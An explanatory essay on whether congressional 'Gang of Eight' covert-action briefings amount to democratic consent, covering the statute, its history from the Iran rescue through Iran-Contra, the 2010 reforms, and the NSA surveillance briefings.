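# Gang of Eight briefings as a form of delegated democratic consent

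## The Gang of Eight and what consent by delegates requires

The Gang of Eight are the eight members of the United States Congress whom the president may brief on the most sensitive covert actions instead of the full intelligence committees. They are the Speaker and the minority leader of the House of Representatives, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking minority member (the senior member from the smaller party) of each chamber's intelligence committee. Congress created this arrangement in 1980.

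Presidents have since pointed to such briefings as evidence that Congress knew of a program and went along with it. In December 2005 President George W. Bush announced that he had authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to monitor some communications without a warrant. His administration defended itself partly by arguing that the White House had briefed the Gang of Eight more than twelve times, which gave its members a chance to voice concerns. Some members denied that they had been given that chance, as Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz recount in a July 2009 memo for Harvard's Belfer Center.

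Both sides in that dispute accepted that briefings took place but disagreed about what the briefings counted as. Their disagreement raises the question of whether a few representatives who hear of a secret decision have consented to it on anyone else's behalf. The same question would arise if a government built transformative AI (AI capable of changing society on the scale of the industrial revolution) in secret and told Congress through the same eight people.

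### The eight seats and their holders

In early December 2026 Republicans control both chambers. Democrats won both in the November midterm elections and take over when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

| Seat | December 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the House | Mike Johnson (R) | Hakeem Jeffries (D), if the House elects him |
| House minority leader | Hakeem Jeffries (D) | Jim Jordan (R) |
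| Senate majority leader | John Thune (R) | Chuck Schumer (D) |
| Senate minority leader | Chuck Schumer (D) | John Thune (R) |
| Chair, House intelligence committee | Rick Crawford (R) | Jim Himes (D), front-runner |
| Ranking member, House intelligence committee | Jim Himes (D) | a Republican |
| Chair, Senate intelligence committee | Tom Cotton (R) | Mark Warner (D), in line for the post |
| Vice chairman, Senate intelligence committee | Mark Warner (D) | a Republican |

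The leadership posts are close to settled. House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11, and he needs a simple majority on the House floor, where his party will have at least 257 of the 435 seats (WGCU, *Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker of the House*, 2026). Republicans have picked Jordan and Thune. Schumer beat Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland in a secret ballot on 1 December (NPR, *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader*, 2026).

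The committee posts are less certain. WSHU's *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026) describes Himes as the front-runner for the House chair, and WVTF's *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* (2026) describes Warner as next in line for the Senate chair. Warner has said one of his first goals as chair would be to set up a regime for testing AI tools before companies release them.

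Each party holds four of the eight seats no matter who wins an election, because every majority post has a matching minority post. Membership also changes little. If Crawford and Cotton stay on as the senior Republicans on their committees, an election that turned over both chambers will have replaced only one member, with Jordan succeeding Johnson, who is leaving the leadership.

A smaller, less formal group, the Gang of Four, consists of the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. By custom, the executive branch often limits certain intelligence briefings to these four. Neither statute nor committee rules appear to provide for the practice, according to *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, an April 2013 report by the Congressional Research Service.

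### Committees, classification, covert action and findings

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence have roughly forty members in total, who are normally the people in Congress told about a secret operation. The committees oversee 18 agencies. Each committee's chair decides which agencies to examine, calls hearings, and drafts the bills that set the agencies' funding and rules.

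Much of what the committees deal with is classified, which means the executive branch restricts who may see it. Officials mark a document confidential, secret or top secret according to the harm they expect from its release, and readers generally need both a security clearance and a work reason to see it. Members of Congress need no clearance because their office entitles them to access, but their staff do. A member who has read a classified document may not share it with a lawyer or outside expert who lacks permission to see it.

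The statute defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. Secretly arming a rebel group would count. Most spying would not, because the statute excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, along with traditional diplomatic, military and law-enforcement work. Lawmakers who objected to the NSA briefings argued on this basis that eavesdropping was not covert action, so the president should not have limited the briefings to the eight.

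Before a covert action begins, the president must make a finding. This is a formal determination, normally in writing, that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Ordinarily, the president must report the finding to both committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", the president may report it to the eight alone, which is called limited notification.

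### The origin of the channel

In the 1970s the president had to tell far more people than the Gang of Eight about covert operations. Under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, which Congress passed largely in reaction to the Watergate scandal, the executive branch reported the CIA's operations to as many as eight congressional committees.

In November 1979 Iranian students overran the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. President Jimmy Carter sent a rescue mission the following April. The Americans called it off after three helicopters developed mechanical trouble, and people died when one of the remaining helicopters then collided with a refuelling plane. Carter had told neither intelligence committee beforehand because he feared the plan would leak. Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed them only afterwards.

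Most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was less content because he took the silence as a sign that the executive branch distrusted the committees. He suggested that a future administration with the same worry could tell a smaller number of members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The Congressional Research Service thinks sentiments like his contributed to the Intelligence Oversight Act, which Congress passed later in 1980. The act cut the reporting list from eight committees to two and let the president limit it to eight people in cases Congress described as "rare".

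Bayh was comparing eight informed members with none, and by that comparison the channel adds to oversight. But it reduces oversight when a president uses it in cases where the two full committees would otherwise have heard everything, and nothing in the 1980 compromise prevented that.

The Iranian case was also an unusually easy one for this kind of channel. A rescue raid lasts a few days, lives depend on surprise, and the outcome is public almost at once. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers believed Congress wanted extra secrecy only for a short period while an operation was under way. When a program runs for years, the eight may be the only members of Congress who ever learn of it while it is secret, so what they can do with that knowledge matters far more.

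### Notification, consultation and consent

"Congress was briefed" can describe three different events, which an everyday example helps to separate. Suppose Ruth, who has moved into a care home, signs a power of attorney authorizing her nephew Daniel to act for her. Months later, a broker finds a buyer for her house and calls Daniel.

The broker might notify Daniel that the sale closes on Friday. Or the broker might consult him by asking whether he thinks the price is fair and listening to the answer, while remaining free to close on Friday whatever he says. Or the broker might need Daniel's signature to complete the sale, in which case Daniel can give or withhold consent.

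We can tell these apart by asking what happens if Daniel objects. After a notification or a consultation, the broker can still go ahead with the sale. Consultation may well change the broker's mind, and much political influence works this way, but the decision stays with the broker.

The 1980 law fits notification and consultation better than it fits consent. It requires the president to give notice. In its accompanying report, the Senate committee gave advance consultation as a purpose and hoped that the exchange would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". But Senator Howard Baker successfully pushed for a provision making clear that Congress has no power of approval over the start of any particular covert action.

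The law does not require the eight to agree, which is a strong argument that a briefing is not consent in the sense of legal approval. But administrations tend to make a looser claim, that the leaders knew, could have made trouble and did not, so the decision was not the president's alone. Some observers hold that an administration would have to think carefully before going ahead without the members' agreement. The eight also have some influence over funding. If a briefed leader has real means of stopping a program and chooses not to use them, silence starts to look like agreement. Whether it should count as agreement also depends on aspects of the leader's situation that the law of approval does not cover.

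### Five conditions for consent by a delegate

Delegated consent is agreement that one person gives for others and is supposed to bind them, or at least justify the decision to them. Daniel's signature is supposed to do this for Ruth. It could fail in five ways, each corresponding to a condition that delegated consent must meet.

The first is authority, which extends only to the kinds of decision that the person represented has handed over. If Ruth's document covers her bank accounts and bills but not her house, Daniel's signature on a sale of the house does not commit her, however good the price. The Gang of Eight's authority is less clear because no comparable document exists. Party colleagues elect the four chamber leaders, and party leaders have a large say over the committee posts (Jeffries appointed Himes as ranking member in 2023). After his nomination, Jeffries spoke mainly about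 the cost of groceries, gas, housing and health care. A vote to make someone party leader grants some authority, but it is debatable whether that includes authority to agree to a secret operation on behalf of the rest of Congress, or of the public.

Daniel also has to know the material facts, meaning those that could reasonably change his answer. If the broker leaves out that the buyer is the broker's brother, or that someone else offered twice as much, Daniel has agreed to a sale that differs from the real one. He doesn't need to know irrelevant details, such as the color of the buyer's car. But the broker, who wants the sale to go through, chooses what to tell him.

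Members of Congress are in much the same position. According to the Belfer Center memo, they will usually not know about an intelligence operation without some cooperation from the executive branch. That cooperation can lapse. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of the Director of National Intelligence after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. The interruptions affected intelligence reports in general, not notices to the Gang of Eight, but they show that the executive branch controls the supply of intelligence to Congress.

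The condition of deliberation requires that a delegate who has all the facts also have a chance to think about them. Daniel might want to read the contract overnight, call a lawyer, and ask a surveyor about the roof. If the broker forbids him to mention the sale to anyone and wants an answer before the call ends, Daniel has the same facts as the broker but cannot judge them. Critics of Gang of Eight briefings have made much the same complaint, that members could not take notes, consult their own counsel, or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

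The fourth condition is the power to refuse effectively. This power is clearest when Daniel's refusal stops the sale. He has a weaker form of it if he can't veto the sale but controls the account from which the broker draws expenses, because he could then make the sale costly or delay it. Supporters of the Gang of Eight process rely on this weaker form when they point out that members who oppose a program can try to withhold its funding. Its value to Daniel depends on whether he can use it before Friday, and whether he can do so without explaining himself to people who aren't allowed to know about the sale.

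Last, Daniel must be answerable to Ruth. She can ask him to account for what he did, cancel the power of attorney, or take him to court. Unlike the other conditions, this one applies after the decision, so Ruth must find out about the sale while she can still act. Voters can reward or punish their representatives in elections, but only for decisions they know about.

Three of these five conditions (information, deliberation and the power to refuse) come from common accounts of what makes a person's consent genuine, such as a patient's consent to surgery. The other two, authority and answerability, come from accounts of what makes one person the representative of another. No statute or court applies the five as a list, and someone else might divide them differently, for instance by treating deliberation as part of information.

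One fair objection is that the test is too strict. Members of Congress vote on long bills they have not read, under pressure from their leaders, and hardly anyone concludes that the resulting laws lack democratic consent. But a member who skips a bill could have read it or had an aide read it, and could have argued and voted against it in public. A member who receives a secret briefing may not have had comparable opportunities. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, except where a delegate plainly has no authority or no way to refuse. A delegate who knows most of the material facts is better placed to consent than one who knows a few.

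Another objection is that Ruth is one person with a house to sell, while the public is millions of people who disagree and never signed anything. The comparison therefore cannot show that the eight leaders are the right people to speak for the country, which is a matter for theories of representation. But it can still show whether they were in a position to agree to anything at all, and an administration that cites their agreement needs at least that to be true.

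Gang of Eight briefings may well differ in which of the five conditions they meet, since a president can use them for a raid that is over in a week or for a program that outlasts several Congresses.

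## Who decides that only eight members are told

The president decides whether to report a covert action to the roughly forty members of the two intelligence committees or only to the eight leaders. No member of Congress has to agree. The rules are in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

### From finding to report

If a covert action is too urgent to wait for a written finding, someone must record the president's decision at once and turn that record into one within 48 hours. Apart from that short gap, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. The president must list in the finding every agency that will fund the action or play a significant part in it, and must specify whether outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private company, will do either. A finding cannot authorize anything that violates the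 Constitution or a statute, and no covert action may aim to influence politics, public opinion or the media in the United States.

The ordinary report to both intelligence committees must be in writing. The president can limit it to the eight members only by determining that extraordinary circumstances make this "essential", and may include other congressional leaders. The president must also give written reasons for the restriction and provide a signed copy of the finding to the chair of each committee.

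The statute does not define "extraordinary circumstances," and the president appears to have sole discretion to decide when they exist, as Alfred Cumming (2006) of the Congressional Research Service observed in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence Activities*. In 1980, Congress expected Gang of Eight briefings to be "rare." In 1991, a joint statement by the House and Senate members who settled the final text of that year's intelligence bill, available from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), reserved the briefings for covert actions of such "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. The members also expected the president to limit knowledge of these actions just as tightly within the executive branch.

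Those expectations are in the explanatory statement, not in the statute. A president who used the channel to hide a merely embarrassing program would defy the conferees, but it would be hard to show a violation of the statute's text as long as the president had determined that secrecy was essential.

### When nobody hears in advance

A president may also start a covert action without telling anyone in Congress. Section 3093 then requires the president to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and to explain why they had no prior notice. Two Congressional Research Service reports differ on when this duty applies. According to *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), it applies whenever the president has notified only the eight, so the full committees would always hear soon afterwards. The April 2013 report applies it only when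 the president has told neither the committees nor the eight. Cumming's memorandum contains both readings, one in the main text and the other in a footnote.

The text supports the 2013 reading. The duty arises when "a finding is not reported pursuant to paragraph (1) or (2)", and paragraph 2 lets the president report to the eight. A president who has told the eight therefore does not have to inform the full committees promptly. The other reading also fits poorly with a rule Congress added in 2010, which gives the president up to 180 days before having to reconsider a restriction. If the committees had already learned everything, there would be nothing left to reconsider.

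| The president's choice | Who receives the finding | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Both full committees | Before the action starts |
| Limited notification | The eight, plus any leaders the president adds | Before the action starts |
| No prior notice | Both full committees | Afterwards, "in a timely fashion" |

Under these rules, a president who wants to keep a program from the full committees for two years does better to brief the eight beforehand than to tell nobody. A president who tells nobody beforehand owes all forty or so members a full account soon after the program starts. The arrangement rewards presidents for telling someone, which is what Birch Bayh wanted after the failed rescue in Iran, but it also lets them keep everyone else uninformed for longer if they brief the eight.

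The president can keep a finding from the other members of the intelligence committees indefinitely. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all committee members or give a new statement of reasons for continuing to restrict it. The 2013 report describes this statement as going to every committee member, but section 3093 requires the president to send it only to the eight. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the section sets no limit on renewals.

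The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees would be told of an action. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said they would do so under procedures that the committees would write. As of 2013, the committees' rules did not appear to contain any. According to members of Congress who took part in the briefings, the procedures that did exist seem to have come from the executive branch's insistence. The president now has explicit statutory power to renew the restriction, but the eight leaders' authority to inform the full committees rests only on Huddleston's statement of what the 1980 law was meant to allow.

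### Iran-Contra and "a few days"

The option of telling nobody became a major controversy after the Iran-Contra affair. Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. It also hoped the sales would free American hostages held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon. On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a finding that authorized a secret transfer of missiles to Iran but did not report it to Congress.

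Several months later the leaders of the Senate committee reached an agreement with William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence. The committee would receive prior notice whenever a continuing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time (Congressional Research Service, 2006). When the senators negotiated these terms, the president had already approved a shipment of this kind without telling them.

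The 1980 law required "timely" notice when the president had not told Congress in advance. But on 17 December 1986, after the arms sales to Iran had become public, Charles Cooper of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion to choose the right moment for making the required notification". On that view, a president could wait most of a year to tell Congress and still comply.

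Both intelligence committees rejected Cooper's opinion. In 1989 the Senate committee asked the new administration of George H. W. Bush to disown it, and the House committee made a similar request in 1990. Bush answered each with a letter saying that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and to give notice "within a few days" in the rest. If he withheld notice for longer, he would do so by asserting his office's constitutional powers.

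The two branches kept arguing over the phrase "in a timely fashion" while they negotiated the reform. Bush refused to sign an earlier version of the bill, and the Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that one of his objections concerned how the accompanying statement explained the phrase. The bill that became law in 1991 kept it. In their joint statement, the conferees wrote that repeating the phrase did not mean they accepted Cooper's opinion, and they adopted Bush's "within a few days" as its meaning. They also conceded that a statute cannot take away a power that the Constitution grants, and that only the courts could settle whether presidents have this power.

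Bush's promise and the conferees' interpretation lead to the same result in most cases, but not when a president wants to withhold notice for a long time, as Reagan did. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, thought that the president should withhold notice for no more than a few days, and said he would contemplate resigning if the delay went on longer.

The 1991 act was the first statute to require that findings be in writing, that they not approve past actions and that they disclose the role of outsiders. It also confined limited notification to covert action and required the executive branch to inform the committees of other intelligence activities.

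### Beyond covert action

Presidents nevertheless kept briefing a smaller group, the Gang of Four, on secrets that were not covert actions. These briefings are older than the intelligence committees. According to Rollins and Lange's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2012), observers described the early ones as oral and often cursory. After 1980 the executive branch used them mainly for programs that collect intelligence.

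The committees' leaders generally accepted this. Bayh recalled that President Carter sometimes told him things he would not tell the whole Senate committee. Bayh and the vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, kept some of these to themselves and passed others on to their colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the House committee, found he had less choice under George W. Bush. He reportedly said that the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots" in restricted briefings.

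The executive branch's legal argument for the practice relies on a clause that requires agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. James Clapper, then the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, argued in 2010 that the clause gave him some latitude over how to inform the committees of very sensitive matters, though not over whether to inform them. He thought that in rare cases he could brief only the chairman and vice chairman. The issue is still open enough that a nominee questionnaire posted by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) includes a question about when such a briefing would be appropriate.

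Cumming read the clause more narrowly. In 1980 the Senate committee had accepted that the executive branch might hold back "certain sensitive aspects" of a program in extremely rare circumstances. Congress did not explicitly recognize a right to hide a program's existence from the committees.

The difference became important when the NSA's surveillance program became public in December 2005. The Bush administration had first told only the Gang of Four, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, though some of the members it briefed later described the briefings as limited to the Gang of Eight. In a memorandum of 18 January 2006, Cumming wrote that the program, as publicly described, appeared to be intelligence collection. If so, the exception for covert action did not apply, and he concluded that limiting notice to the eight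 "would appear to be inconsistent with the law". He added that the administration could cite the "due regard" clause and the committee leaders' past acceptance of restricted briefings.

Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2006), sent the Congressional Research Service a sharp rebuttal two weeks later. He argued that the law requires reports to committees and does not entitle each member to a briefing. He pointed out that chairmen customarily receive many required reports on their committee's behalf. He also relied on a provision that directs the president and the committees to establish reporting procedures. He wrote that he and the committee's senior Democrat had received full briefings, in line with practices that the committee and the president had developed under that provision.

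If telling a chairman already counted as telling the committee, as the argument about committees holds, Congress would have had little reason to write a special exception that lets presidents tell only the leaders about covert actions. The argument about procedures is harder to dismiss, because the provision exists and Cumming had not discussed it. But the 1980 record suggests that Congress meant the full membership of each committee to adopt the procedures. If an informal understanding is enough, a chairman and a president can agree not to tell the other members anything.

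Even officials who ran the agencies disagreed about which programs were covert actions. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the new Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither the surveillance program nor the CIA's detention and interrogation program had been a covert action or belonged in the Gang of Eight channel. Michael Hayden, the recently departed CIA director, said in April 2009 that the interrogation program "began life as a covert action". The Federation of American Scientists described the discrepancy as unresolved. Blair's caveat that he did not yet have access to the classified details lends some support to Hayden's account, as does a PBS interview in which the CIA lawyer John Rizzo discussed the sweeping authority that the president granted after the attacks of September 2001 as a finding for a new covert action program.

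Both men could be partly right. A program to capture and hold suspects abroad might begin as covert action, while questioning them is mainly a way of gathering intelligence, which falls outside the definition of covert action. If the interrogation program was a covert action, the president could lawfully notify only the eight members by determining that this limit was essential. If it was intelligence collection, the committees had a claim to hear about it. The executive branch decides which label applies before anyone in Congress knows there is something to dispute.

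### The attempt to move the decision to Congress

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to stop the president from deciding which members were briefed. Its version of the annual intelligence bill deleted the Gang of Eight provision and required each intelligence committee to write its own procedures for sensitive notifications. All committee members would generally have been briefed on covert actions, unless the committee itself chose to limit a briefing to a smaller group.

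Democrats controlled the House, and a Democratic president, Barack Obama, opposed the change. On 8 July 2009 the White House said it "strongly objects" to the provision and that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto if it stayed in the bill. It cited a decades-long tradition of comity between the branches on intelligence matters. The Federation of American Scientists replied that the tradition dated only from 1980 and that Congress had already elaborated on it in 1991.

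Under the committee's approach, the executive branch would still have made the first assessment of how sensitive an action was, because members cannot judge that until somebody tells them about the action. Written procedures could have reduced this problem by setting categories in advance. For instance, a committee might have agreed that only its leaders would hear about hostage rescues until the hostages were safe, and that all members would hear about programs expected to last more than a month.

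The Senate committee kept the president's power and tightened the conditions on it. The House eventually accepted the Senate's proposals, which became law in October 2010. That law introduced the 180-day review and required the president to give written reasons for a restriction. The president must now also notify the eight in writing when a covert action changes significantly, and keep a record of which members received a finding and when.

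The president must tell all committee members that a finding has gone only to the eight and give them a general description of it, consistent with the reasons for the restriction. This notice is the most important gain for ordinary members, because a member who knows that something exists can at least ask the chair about it. But the section sets no deadline for the notice, and the president decides how much the description contains. While the deal was still pending, Jim Arkedis, a former intelligence analyst, wrote in *Gang of Eight Isn't Enough* (2010) that he expected the White House and Congress to interpret "general information" differently.

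Arkedis was more hopeful about another part of the deal, which he understood to let any of the eight register opposition with the Director of National Intelligence, possibly on behalf of another committee member. Section 3093 contains no such procedure. The president has to record who received the finding and when, but not whether any of them objected.

### Military operations

Section 3093 does not cover every secret use of force. The government secretly planned the June 2025 intervention in Iran, the January 2026 capture of Maduro and the 2026 war with Iran, but it did not mean to hide its role afterwards, so none of them fits the definition of covert action. The definition excludes traditional military activities, which are, roughly, operations under an American military commander, during or shortly before hostilities, where the United States will acknowledge its part in the overall operation.

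Other rules apply to sensitive military activities. The House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees oversee them and typically do not hear about them in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to the Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president pro tempore, usually the longest-serving senator of the majority party, has no seat in the Gang of Eight.

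Section 3093 therefore gives the eight no right to hear about an openly acknowledged airstrike before it happens. A president may telephone them anyway, but the section does not require a president who calls one party's leaders to call the other's. These calls are weaker evidence of consent than a statutory briefing, because the president chooses which members to tell as well as how many.

The line between covert action and traditional military activity is not always clear. The conferees noted in 1991 that an operation by uniformed forces might not count as covert action even if the CIA's secret support for it did. The hostage rescue that led Congress to create the channel is a borderline case. The Congressional Research Service classes it as a covert action, but a president who ordered a similar raid today might well treat it as a traditional military activity, which would not require telling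 the eight beforehand.

### Leaks and safety

The main defense of limited notification is that each additional person who knows a secret might reveal it, carelessly or on purpose. During the debate over the Iranian rescue, a senior Republican on the Senate committee said, "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life." Leon Panetta, Obama's first CIA director, was more cautious during his confirmation, saying that if disclosure would put lives at risk, it might be prudent to tell only the leaders of the two committees. He also promised to seek an understanding with those leaders about when to tell the full committees. Arkedis worried more about deliberate leaks than carelessness, since a wider circle would include more politicians who might gain from a premature disclosure.

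The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it rests on the number of people told rather than on what members have done. Clapper and Panetta defended restricted briefings without citing an operation that a briefed member had exposed. The more recent accusation of leaking is weak evidence by itself, because it came from the Director of National Intelligence's team, whose office controls the supply of information. Bayh thought fear of punishment would keep members quiet. "Any leaker of that information would be hung up by his thumbs," he said of the rescue plan. Nobody has tested that belief either, and a leak is often hard to trace to one person.

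The restriction protects secrecy more when few other people know about a program. Telling both full committees adds about 36 members to the eight. If 300 officials and contractors already know, that enlarges the group by about 12 percent. If only a dozen officials know, it nearly triples the group, from 20 people to 56. Both figures leave out congressional staff and assume members are as likely to leak as officials. The 1991 conferees' expectation of equal secrecy inside the executive branch therefore matters a good deal, because a president who has told hundreds of officials gains little secrecy by leaving out three dozen legislators.

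Section 3093 also applies the same 180-day interval regardless of how long the danger lasts, whether the operation is a rescue raid that is over in a week or a surveillance program that runs for years.

### Authority to listen and authority to agree

The risk of leaks can justify telling only a few members, but it does not explain why the president should decide when to do so. The House's 2009 proposal showed that Congress could separate the question of how many members are told from the question of who decides, and the White House threatened a veto over who decides.

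One defense of the existing rule is that Congress fixed the eight seats by statute and each party fills four of them, so the president does not choose the eight members. Congress also gave the president the power to limit briefings to them, and kept that power in 1991 and 2010. A president who uses it properly is following a procedure that the whole Congress enacted.

But Congress enacted a procedure for giving notice. Suppose Ruth's power of attorney names several relatives and lets the broker call only Daniel when a sale is urgent. That clause authorizes Daniel to take the call, but whether he may approve the sale for the others depends on the rest of the document. The broker also has a reason to call only Daniel, since calling all the relatives would be more likely to reach one who objects.

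Section 3093 specifies who may receive a finding and lets the President, who wants the action to go ahead, choose between informing the full intelligence committees and informing only eight members. It does not give the eight power to approve the action for their colleagues, and the same law denies that power even to the full committees. An administration that presents the eight members' silence as Congress's agreement therefore needs another source for their authority to agree.

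## What briefed members may do: the NSA surveillance briefings

Even if the eight leaders had authority to agree to a program on Congress's behalf, their agreement would mean little unless they could also think the program over and refuse it. The NSA's warrantless surveillance program is a good test of whether they could, because officials briefed congressional leaders on it for more than four years before the public knew, and investigators later collected many of the documents.

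### The rules of the briefing room

Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to President Bush on 4 January 2006, soon after the NSA surveillance program became public. She complained that briefed members could not take notes, consult lawyers or talk to committee colleagues.

Section 3093 contains none of these rules. The claim that the executive branch imposed them is based on the accounts of members who took part. The only document the Congressional Research Service cited for it was Harman's letter, which she wrote during a public quarrel with the White House.

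Better evidence came from inside the executive branch. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review the program. The inspectors general published an *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), and a New York Times lawsuit later led the government to release a redacted version of their full classified report (2015).

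The full report confirms that the White House decided who in Congress could know about the program. Michael Hayden, then director of the NSA, could clear operational staff at the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, but he needed White House approval to clear members of Congress, judges and the NSA's own inspector general. The inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002, ten months after it began.

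In 1980 the Senate committee suggested that each committee might choose members to receive highly sensitive information on its behalf. The committees apparently never wrote the procedures Congress expected of them, so members at a briefing had only the administration's terms to go by.

Those terms protected secrecy less than they might seem to. Soon after Bush authorized the program, Hayden explained it to 80 to 90 people in a conference room. The first congressional briefing included four members. Even if only those members and the people in the conference room knew about the program, letting each member bring one lawyer with a security clearance would have increased the number who knew by less than 5 percent.

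### Lawful ways around the rules

A member who had doubts about a program could lawfully do several things about them, though each had a cost.

Of the members' options, asking a lawyer would have disclosed the least. The intelligence committees employ lawyers who hold security clearances, and the law professor Kathleen Clark has argued that members are entitled to counsel when they oversee intelligence. Her position is consistent with section 3093, which lets the president limit who receives a finding but does not forbid recipients from seeking legal advice. The executive branch could reply that the lawyers would also need a work-related reason to see the material, and that the agencies decide who has one. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

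A member could also have told the rest of the committee. Senator Huddleston had expected the eight to do this when they judged the time right. As of 2013, the Congressional Research Service still listed it as an open question whether the eight had ever done so.

Both chambers also have procedures for releasing classified information over a president's objection. In the Senate, the intelligence committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest, then notifies the president. If the president objects in writing within five days, the committee can send the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes. The House rule is similar. In January 2018 the House committee's Republican majority used it for a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump approved the release.

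Both procedures begin with a committee vote. A Gang of Eight member who wanted to use either one would first have to tell the committee about the program, which the briefing rules forbid.

The Constitution also gives a lone member some protection for disclosing classified information. Under the Speech or Debate Clause, nobody outside Congress may hold senators or representatives to account for what they say during legislative work. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause protected what he did at the meeting, but not his arrangements with a private publisher.

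A member who revealed a secret program in a floor speech would inform foreign enemies as well as colleagues, so a member who merely doubted the program's legality would rarely do so. The Speech or Debate Clause also does not stop a chamber from punishing its own members, whom it can expel by a two-thirds vote.

But Gravel spoke in a subcommittee, which suggests that the clause would also protect a member who described a program to fellow committee members behind closed doors. If so, the law left the eight freer than the briefing rules implied, and they bear some responsibility for staying quiet. Even without a legal prohibition, the executive branch could discourage them from speaking. It controlled future briefings, and a member who had told others might not be invited again. That member would also be an obvious suspect if a newspaper later reported on the program.

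### No power to veto

A member who managed to consult everybody would still have had no vote on the program. The provision that Senator Howard Baker, then the Republican minority leader, secured in 1980 states that nothing in the law makes the intelligence committees' approval "a condition precedent to the initiation of any significant anticipated intelligence activity", meaning that the law does not require their approval before such an activity begins.

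Congress probably could not give eight members a veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision on its own. The Court held that to overrule the executive branch in that way, Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and present it to the president, which eight members cannot do alone.

Baker's provision covers only the start of an activity. Congress can still end an activity by passing a law or refusing to fund it, but passing a law takes the votes of hundreds of members, who cannot vote against a program they have never heard of. A leader who wants to stop a secret program therefore has to persuade the administration or tell more people.

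In December 2005 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, protested that the administration had never given the members it briefed an opportunity to approve or disapprove of the NSA program. The law did not entitle them to one, but his complaint matters if the administration wants to count their silence as agreement, because members who were never asked to approve the program did not approve it by staying silent.

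### The first briefings

On 1 October 2001 Hayden told members of the intelligence committees how the NSA had expanded its surveillance under its existing powers since the September attacks. Three days later Bush secretly gave the agency new powers. It could now intercept international telephone calls and internet messages without a court order if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It could also collect records of which telephone numbers and internet addresses had been in contact. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get a special court's approval before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence.

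Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, was uneasy about what she had heard on 1 October and wrote to Hayden ten days later. She was concerned about "whether, and to what extent" the NSA had specific presidential authorization for its operations. She had told her staff to find out more, but they could not get answers, partly because of what she considered an overly broad reading of a presidential directive on sharing information with Congress. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), published by Pelosi's office, includes her letter and Hayden's reply.

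Hayden answered on 18 October. In the released part of his reply, he wrote that he had been trying to explain how he had used his own authorities to adjust the NSA's collection and reporting. He may well have described his briefing accurately. But Bush had signed a specific authorization a week before Pelosi raised the subject, and the first recorded briefing on that authorization came a week after Hayden replied.

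This letter is evidence of what an ordinary committee briefing allows. Pelosi could reflect on what she had heard, have her staff work on it, and put a precise question in writing. Her office later published the letter alongside her objections to the warrantless program, but it is poor evidence of what she thought of that program, because she was responding to a briefing that took place before the program existed.

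On 25 October, three weeks after the program began, Hayden and White House officials briefed Pelosi and the three other leaders of the intelligence committees: Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. According to NSA figures that the inspectors general reported, Hayden and his successor, Keith Alexander, gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff between that day and 17 January 2007. Only 17 took place before the press revealed the program in December 2005.

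Seventeen briefings in about fifty months is roughly one every three months. Over the same period, Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, or more than thirty times. The other 32 briefings took place in the thirteen months after the press reports made the program public, at about seven times the earlier rate.

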